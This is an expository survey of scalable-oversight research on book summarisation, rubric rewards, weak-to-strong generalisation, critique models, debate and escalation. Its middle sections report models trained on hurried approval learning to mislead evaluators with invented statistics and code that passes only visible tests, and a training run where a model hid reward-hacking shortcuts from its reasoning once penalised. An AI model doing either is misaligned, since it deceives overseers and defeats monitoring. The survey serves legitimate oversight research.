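A label takes the most time when the labeller must read a lot first. A person would normally have to read a whole novel to judge a summary of it. If reading 5,000 words takes 15 to 30 minutes, reading a 100,000-word novel takes five to ten hours.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, avoided most of that reading at OpenAI by splitting the task, in the spirit of amplification and recursive reward modelling:

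1. A simple program cuts the book into passages.
2. GPT-3 summarises each passage.
3. It then summarises groups of these summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book.
4. Labellers write example summaries or compare two of the model's at any level, and the model trains on their work.

When Wu and colleagues trained models to summarise books, a labeller judging the summary of a passage read only that passage. At higher levels, where the model condensed earlier summaries, the labeller read those summaries instead of the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each label would have cost more than 50 times as much if it had been based on the whole book. They saved more by training on only part of each book. Models trained on just the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary combining them did about as well on whole books as models trained at every level.

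To test the models' summaries, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Some human summaries received the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

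Splitting books into passages caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller who saw only the passage could easily have approved this. At the next level up, labellers judged each summary against the summaries below it, so they would have treated the proposal as a fact. Summaries of whole books scored lower than those from any single step, as errors accumulated from one level to the next.

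The method therefore produced many more labels per hour, but each label covered less. Labellers checked each summary against its immediate source, and nobody checked the final summary against the book until the evaluation. The same weakness would matter with a long medical record, where a minor test result may become important only in light of a diagnosis years later.

### Written principles and rubrics

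In the book project, people still had to judge samples of the model's work at every level. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic did without any human labels of which answers were harmful. People instead wrote a short list of principles. The model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then trained on the rewritten versions. A model then used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and its choices trained the reward model.

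Developers can edit a principle without commissioning new labels. The model still learned to be helpful from human comparisons. The method also relies on the model's ability to recognise harm. A principle against dangerous medical advice does not help if the model has learned the wrong dose.

In rubric training, experts write a separate rubric for each training question. The language model writes many answers to the question, an automated judge scores each answer against the rubric, and the score serves as the reward. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used this approach for medicine and science, but had language models draft the rubrics from reference answers.

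Suppose experts spend an hour writing a rubric for each of 1,000 questions, and the model answers each question 64 times during training. Writing the rubrics takes 1,000 hours, while grading all 64,000 answers by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 21,000. Experts also need to label some answers so that developers can check whether the judge applies the criteria properly, as OpenAI's physicians did for HealthBench.

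| Source of the reward | Human work it removes | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | Grading every training answer | Comparing thousands of answers, and again as the model changes |
| Step-by-step book summaries | Reading the whole book for each label | Writing and comparing summaries of short texts |
| Written principles | Labelling harmful answers | Writing principles, and comparing answers for helpfulness |
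| Rubric scores | Comparing or grading answers to each question | Writing or approving criteria and weights, and checking the judge |

Rubric scores are also a proxy for answer quality, so enough training on them will probably lead to over-optimisation. A model could learn to include a sentence for every criterion while neglecting what the experts forgot to list. Its score would keep rising, and only an expert who read the full answers would notice the problem. If the rubric doesn't say how to weigh competing criteria, the model would learn whatever weighting the judge happens to apply.

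### Training on hurried approval

When people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, a model trained on their approval may learn to sound right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 150 hours of human evaluation in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a different model wrote short programs and earned a reward for each one that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The researchers chose this rule to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

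The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after this training. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The researchers knew which answers were right because several people had worked out the answers to the story questions without a time limit, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

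| Measure | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers that evaluators approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

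The models' accuracy hardly improved, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase.

After training, the models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Before training, a model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. The programs written after training were also harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing most of the hidden ones. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier.

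In the programming task, the share of wrong programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52%. If the five experts in the worked example had the same drop, they would catch 19 of the 36 serious errors in their screened pile instead of 25, in the same 40 hours of reading.

### The dispute over the experiment

The training set-up had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, or a few hundred words. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the shortened text. The reward models were not given any of the story. The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward could not favour it, so the main way to earn a high reward was to be persuasive.

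Chandna and colleagues repeated the story-task training with the general reward, using a newer model and giving the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment. About a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text, though they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

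Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many training systems cut long texts short, and that hiding the story imitates a rater who has no time to check it. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because the average story would take 11 to 22 minutes to read at the speed above, and their evaluators had three minutes. But the original paper did not mention the missing text and presented its training as ordinary practice.

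An artificial experiment can show that an effect is possible and, if the researchers change one condition at a time, identify its cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct instead of for appearing correct, the models became more accurate, and evaluators mistook their remaining errors for correct answers far less often. Together with the critique, this is good evidence that a grader without the facts can teach a model to mislead people. It is weak evidence of how often that happens in commercial training, where developers try to give the grader the information it needs. Scarce expert time is better spent on fewer labels, each made with the source open, because a larger number of hurried labels may reward the wrong thing.

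### Weak teachers and strong students

Sometimes even unlimited time would not make the labels right, because the supervisor knows less than the model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by letting a small model play the part of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model then trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. The measure of success is

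gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is a test score and the ceiling is the score of the copy that saw the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 learned from labels produced by a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. It typically recovered about half the gap between that teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. A student that copied its teacher would recover none of it. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model had already acquired much of the needed ability in its first stage of training, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. An extra training term that favoured the student's own confident answers raised the recovered share to nearly 80%.

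The method did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. On this task, the student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This discouraging result is the one that matters most for replacing expert judgement in RLHF.

Students also picked up some of their teachers' mistakes, especially when training went on too long. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points for chatbot preferences and 15 for the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for limiting how long the student trains. Its error bounds depend on the teacher's accuracy and on how well the teacher's confidence matches that accuracy.

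Burns and colleagues warn that it may be harder for a model to outperform its supervisors when they are people rather than small models. Language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, so human errors may be easier for them to imitate than a small model's. That writing also contains correct answers to tasks like the ones in the experiment, but it may contain none for problems beyond human ability.

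In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents worked on this research problem. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they recovered 97% of the gap, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents used 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour.

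The agents replaced researchers' labour, but people still chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The scoring relied on known correct answers, which let the agents try many ideas quickly and keep the ones that worked. This search resembles best-of-n sampling, so some of the 97% gap recovery may reflect a good fit to the particular models and data in the test. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The share of the gap recovered also doesn't measure how good the ceiling is. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that recovers 97% of the gap is still wrong about one time in five.

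### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can save time by reading it for signs of cheating. In training, cheating means taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as writing code that only satisfies the tests. Supervisors may be tempted to punish a model whenever it mentions a plan to cheat.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

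The shortcuts did not become rarer. Features of the answers associated with cheating became 26% more common during the run, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In that case, a supervisor who relied on the reasoning would have seen fewer warnings while the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

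This was a small run, and no released model came from it, so the figures do not measure how often Gemini takes shortcuts without mentioning them. In a similar run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google now cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who follow that rule give up an easy training signal, but they keep the reasoning useful to the people and automated monitors who read it later.

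## Experiments with human readers given critiques or debates

Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed more errors after a model had learned to win their approval. Other researchers have tried to help readers catch more errors by giving them AI assistance with judging. Most of these trials measured accuracy carefully but tracked how long readers took only loosely, if at all.

### Sandwiching

To test AI help, researchers need to know the right answers and find readers who can't judge the outputs well on their own. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a design that meets both conditions. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then use the model to do the task as reliably as they can, without help from experts or anything experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result. A method that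 brings non-experts close to the experts' standard might also work on problems where no expert is better than the model.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the first test in 2022, in which the non-experts could question the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. A data-labelling company recruited two groups of five people, who answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chat model's help and then 100 different ones without it. One group had exam questions from MMLU. The other had questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story.

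| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions, five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. On the stories, the model's help closed 63% of the gap between people working alone and readers with unlimited time, within the same five minutes. Participants found their own ways of checking the model. Some asked it for a quotation containing the answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. Others reset the conversation and asked again to see whether the model would contradict itself.

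The results come from four people per task. In each group, one person working alone scored far above the others and above the model (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories). Bowman and colleagues excluded both because they did not fit the non-expert role. The exclusion follows from the design, but it also removes the readers a weaker model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which no supervisor of a real system would.

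Confidence did not reliably identify the remaining errors. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they had little knowledge of their own to check them against.

### Critiques of summaries

A critique model lists possible flaws in an output, which may include flaws that a person questioning a chatbot would never ask about. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested such a model at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Labellers received a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and a short summary of one aspect of it. They wrote down every flaw they could find in the summary, with no time limit. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

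Labellers with help listed about 50% more flaws. To check whether they were simply accepting bad suggestions, the researchers included summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries considered 71% of the other critiques valid when the labeller had help and 73% when the labeller did not. The share of false alarms therefore hardly changed, but their number rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary because there were more critiques.

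With help, labellers in this experiment were more accurate but took slightly longer because they had more to write. If the five experts in the worked example improved as much, they would catch 16 of the 36 serious errors in their screened pile instead of 10, in the same 40 hours.

Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most of the model's critiques pointed out something missing from the summary. This helps because a reader can't see an omission on the page. But Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can detect flaws that their critiques leave out. Models were better at picking the better of their own answers than people were when relying on the models' critiques, and this gap did not shrink as models grew.

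### Planted bugs and invented ones

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code that ChatGPT had written for realistic requests. They trained a critic, CriticGPT, on contractors' rankings of critiques. For most of the training data, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into the code, described it, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to look for, and critics trained without planted bugs were much worse.

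The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. A typical review took them about 50 minutes, and they could run the code and consult manuals. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers. For ChatGPT's own bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, even though a human rater had already noticed every one of these bugs.

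McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weak results mainly to the shortness of their reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with some of the software libraries, and then to some bugs being very hard to spot. Better programmers would have narrowed the gap, but these reviewers were typical of the people whose judgements trained the model.

The models also reported more trivial faults than people did, and more bugs that did not exist. A longer list of problems is more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

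reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques that miss fewer bugs but contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus size would be best for training. In high-stakes work a missed bug usually does more harm than a false alarm, but false alarms use up the reader's time. If each takes five minutes to dismiss, two per output would take up half of a 20-minute check.

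The trial also tested whether a person with the critic did better than the critic alone. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than reviewers without it, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, and at a given rate of false claims, they were more thorough. The reviewers deleted the model's comments more often than they added their own, so a team of this kind removes false alarms well but catches few bugs that the model has missed.

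In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much in only 6% of cases. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the higher rate reflects its ability to pick out worse answers as well as the help its critiques gave contractors in judging them.

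### Debate about a hidden story

A single critic can mislead a reader who cannot check its claims. Debate adds an opponent, and in theory an honest debater can expose a liar. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with people in every role. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could stop at any time and lost a few points for each extra round.

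For comparison, the researchers invented consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The expert's answer is correct half the time. This setup imitates the worst case of training on human feedback, in which the rater can't tell a true answer from a false one.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked good evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before the honest debater could rebut a lie.

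Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0, which Michael and colleagues count as a reduction of about a third. But each round of debate contained more text, so the judge read only about a tenth less in total. The reduction was larger compared with reading the whole story, since the debaters' quotations revealed just 3.5% of it.

Debate did not help judges when GPT-4 took the experts' place. They were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated its quotations and was bad at lying. In consultancies, judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%).

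A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters on the same kind of story in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A model generated 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. After three rounds, with at most 900 words in all, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time. They scored 78% with a consultant and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript, which takes less human effort.

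Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is some of the best evidence for debate's central assumption, that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

### When the judge can see everything

Hiding the story from judges explains much of these gains. A judge who has never seen the story can do little better than guess, so almost any genuine quotation helps. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that the judge could not refute. They also found that a language model with the full text answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. A person who could trust that model would get more answers right by accepting its answers than by judging debates.

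A doctor checking a drafted reply can usually open the patient's record but lacks the time to read all of it. A trial imitating this would need to give one group of judges the debate and another group the story, with the same amount of time for each. Neither trial did this. Two experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022 came closer, because their judges worked under a time limit. Human-written debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve those judges' accuracy.

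In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of hidden text from that of debate. They replaced human judges with language models, which let them run nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant.

- Where the judge could not see the source article, debate beat answering without help for every judge except the weakest. But judges who simply read the article did better still.
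- Where nothing was hidden, as in mathematics, logic and science questions, debate beat consultancy but gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than without them.

One round of debate worked as well as three, which suggests that a judge's reading could be shorter still.

Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant is wrong half the time and real assistants are not. They therefore also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text questions without one. In consultancy, judges found the model about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges noticed the model's errors much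 more often but also rejected more of its right answers.

Overall accuracy was no higher with debate than with consultancy. Most of the model's answers were right, so the loss from rejecting right answers cancelled or outweighed the gain from rejecting wrong ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this trade-off for a high-stakes service, because accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

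Later work with AI judges has narrowed down when debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Engels compared debate with three other games between a weak overseer and a strong system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but the rate fell in all four games as the difference grew.

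### Contested claims and newer models

The story trials used fiction so that judges would start without an opinion, but people who check medical or scientific claims often have one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 Americans who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as claims about how well cloth masks block particles compared with surgical ones. They gave an initial verdict, spent three rounds reading arguments from and questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one consultant, and then gave a final verdict. The models had reference sources to cite.

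Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The difference came mainly from participants with mainstream views, who switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions. Sceptics improved under both, and the difference between the two could be chance. Of all participants who began with the right verdict and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong one, half changed their minds, so a single persuasive adviser can leave a reader worse off than no adviser.

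Carro and colleagues ran the newest of these trials. They used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant, and collected 507 human decisions across five versions of the experiment. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each participant read one debate of at most 600 words, and no source was hidden from them.

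| Protocol | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of a small group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant, but they are less impressive than they look because the single judges began below the 50% expected from guessing. A debate that only made them doubt their first answer and choose at random would have raised their score by nearly nine points. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few people, the debate group's final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 48.8%.

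Voting raised accuracy further but needs several readers for each claim. Discussion among the readers after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

The same questions were much easier for AI models. Without any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 answered about 85% correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 93%. Debate raised GPT-5.2 to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. A person who had read a debate between strong models was far less accurate than a weaker model that had read no debate. Because people are less accurate on questions like these, the case for a human judge depends on the chance that models share an error, or have a reason to deceive, that a person would not.

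Debate may be more useful for training models, as its inventors intended, than for helping judges reach individual verdicts. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gave the first evidence that training with debate makes a model less likely to exploit its grader than ordinary training on AI feedback does. The judge was another model, so the result does not show how many human verdicts such training would need.

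### What the reading costs

Some of these trials allow a rough comparison of the time that readers spent with what they gained from it.

| Task and help | Reading time per item | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, chat model | Five minutes at most, with or without help | 48.6% right | 76.8% right |
| Hidden flaws in summaries, critiques | No limit, and about the same with or without help | 27% found | 45% found |
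| Hidden-story questions, AI debate | About nine minutes or more | 60% right | 88% right |
| COVID-19 claims, AI debate | About 11 minutes | 63.2% right | 70.1% right |

Khan and colleagues' judges worked more than 1,000 hours and made 6,476 judgements, including practice rounds and consultancies, which is about nine minutes per judgement. Reading the story would take 15 to 30 minutes at the speed Bowman and colleagues assume. Debate therefore appears to have saved the judges a third or more of the time needed to read the story, with accuracy slightly below that of people who had read it.

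Debate added to the time readers spent on the COVID-19 claims. Judging 100 claims at 11 minutes each takes 18 hours and produces about seven more correct verdicts than the participants' first impressions, or one for every 2.7 hours of reading. For the hidden stories, each additional correct verdict takes about 33 minutes. Both figures count only human time, and the readers in both trials were paid members of the public. Specialists cost more per hour, and their first impressions would probably be better, so a debate would have fewer errors to correct.

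Using readers' confidence to decide which verdicts to accept can save checking time. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. Carro and colleagues found a weaker effect. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75% when they kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of the verdicts met that standard, so someone would still have to settle the other 72%.

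### From story puzzles to expert work

Much of this evidence comes from lay people answering multiple-choice questions about short stories, so it may not apply to expert review in a hospital or a bank. The lay judges couldn't read the story, whereas expert reviewers can get the facts but lack time, and have to find faults without a list of possible answers. McAleese and colleagues call the story questions a "toy setting" and present their own work as a way to address this limitation. Their reviewers had relevant experience, could run the code and had no answer options to choose between. The best reply to the concern about expert review is that AI critiques made these reviewers' work more thorough.

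The reply is limited because the code was short and fitted in a single file, whereas real bugs can spread over many parts of a program. Also, the reviewers' main failing was brevity, which a list of suggestions is well suited to fix, so a reviewer who is already thorough has less to gain from one.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code unaided, starting from a ChatGPT review, or starting from a review that the researchers wrote to cover every major fault and rephrased to look like ChatGPT's. The developers kept 89% of the issues that the AI reviews raised. They concentrated on the lines these reviews mentioned and could overlook faults elsewhere. Compared with unaided reviewers, those who started from an AI review found more trivial issues but did less well on severe ones. They saved no time, because they had to check the AI's comments, and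 they were no more confident in the result.

In both code studies, people edited a list of suggestions more than they added to it, so whether the list helps depends on how good it is. If reviewers check only what the model flags, they can't catch more bugs than the model finds. Critic models have improved greatly since 2024, and OpenAI later used an AI reviewer on its own code, so a list from a current model should miss less. But the remaining bugs would be the ones the model can't detect, and a reviewer who relies on the list is unlikely to find them.

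In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked claims using either a model's explanation of whether the claim was true or passages from a search engine. Those given explanations relied on them too much when they were wrong, and the researchers advise against replacing the passages with explanations when the stakes are high. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two further studies in which people were hard to help once they had seen an answer from an AI system they knew was usually right.

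Readers may do better if they form their own view before seeing the model's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams did worse when the AI system answered before the person had tried the problem, and some of their own participants preferred to collect facts from the model before asking for its conclusion. But for an expert with 20 minutes per output, an independent first reading uses up most of the time the help was meant to save.

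## Experiments on choosing which outputs a person checks

A person who checks mostly correct outputs will find few errors, however good the help they get. Escalation tries to send people the outputs that are likely to be wrong. In its simplest form, a system accepts an automated judge's verdict when the judge's confidence is above a threshold and sends every other output to a person.

### Confidence and thresholds

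A developer can measure a model's confidence by the probability the model assigned to the word it chose, the number it gives when asked how sure it is, or the share of repeated attempts that reach the same answer. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are right.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out where to spend a fixed number of reviews when confidence is calibrated. Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a drafted reply is unsafe. The system blocks replies above an upper threshold, sends those below a lower one, and passes the rest to a person. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the person is always right, a review removes on average

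the smaller of p and 1 − p

errors. This is greatest at p = 50%, so the reviews should go to the replies closest to 50%.

A developer can also set the threshold to achieve a chosen level of agreement with people. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) does this for automated judges, starting with cheap ones and passing uncertain cases to stronger ones. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the comparisons. Under that guarantee, people could still reject up to a fifth of the accepted verdicts.

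### When a review pays for itself

The right threshold depends on four quantities:

- r is the chance that the automated verdict is wrong.
- L is the cost of an error that nobody catches.
- C is the cost of a review.
- k is the chance that a review fixes the error, if there is one.

Accepting the verdict costs r × L on average. Reviewing it costs C + r × (1 − k) × L, because some errors survive the review. The review is therefore worth its cost if r × k × L is greater than C, or

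r > C / (k × L).

Suppose 20 minutes of an expert's time costs $50, an uncaught error costs $5,000, and a review fixes 80% of errors. The threshold is then 50/(0.8 × 5,000), or 1.25%. In the worked example, 3% of outputs contain a serious error, so reviewing even a randomly chosen output would be worth the cost. By this rule the service should hire more experts. Until it does, its five experts can review only 120 outputs, and they should choose those with the largest expected saving, r × k × L − C.

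Reviewers can also overturn verdicts that were right. If they do this with probability s, and a spoiled verdict costs as much as an uncaught error, a review is worth its cost only if

r × k − (1 − r) × s > C / L.

With r at 5%, k at 80% and s at 5%, the left side is 4% − 4.75% = −0.75%, so reviewing such outputs would do harm even if it took no labour.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, consider the special case of a reviewer who is equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong. Sending a group of outputs to that reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that group. They tested this on a model that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The model was right on about 93% of the days that their system sent to a reviewer. Overall accuracy fell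 from 92.7% to 91.3% with simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time, and rose to 93.6% with ones who were right 95% of the time.

One kind of mistake is often worse than the other, and the system then needs a separate threshold for each kind of prediction. In Yu and colleagues' example, missing a dangerously warm day is 100 times as bad as having to do one review, and a false alarm is three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, the system should escalate a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance is above 33%. A hospital might likewise have a person check nearly every reply that tells a patient to stay at home, and far fewer of those that tell a patient to come in.

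A 1% threshold requires very precise estimates of risk. Yu and colleagues trained a second model on six signals to predict the first one's errors. It ranked the errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. When the researchers moved the first model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but the confidence rule sent only 8% to 36% to review. A check for unfamiliar inputs detected the change, but it flagged every day at every station, so people would have had to review everything.

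### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

These calculations need measurements of real reviewers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best, from a trial at Google DeepMind. People and an AI system checked the same 1,918 sentences, taken from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the gold label.

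The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, then used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of remaining attempts that gave that verdict as its confidence.

The researchers recruited the 475 human raters through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and did not select them for skill at fact-checking. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers described the design as a version of sandwiching, with the AI checker between these raters and expert fact-checkers.

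The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of five or six raters was right on 80.6% (84.7% according to an appendix). Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people rated only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's verdict stood for the rest. It reached 91.3% when raters of those 280 could see the web evidence that the AI had found.

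The gain came entirely from those 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, the majority vote of unaided raters on 71.3%, and the majority vote of raters with evidence on 84.5%.

| Who judges the 280 least certain sentences | Right among the 280 | Right among the other 1,638 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 169 | 1,513 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People without help | 200 | 1,513 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
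| People with evidence | 237 | 1,513 | 1,750 (91.2%) |
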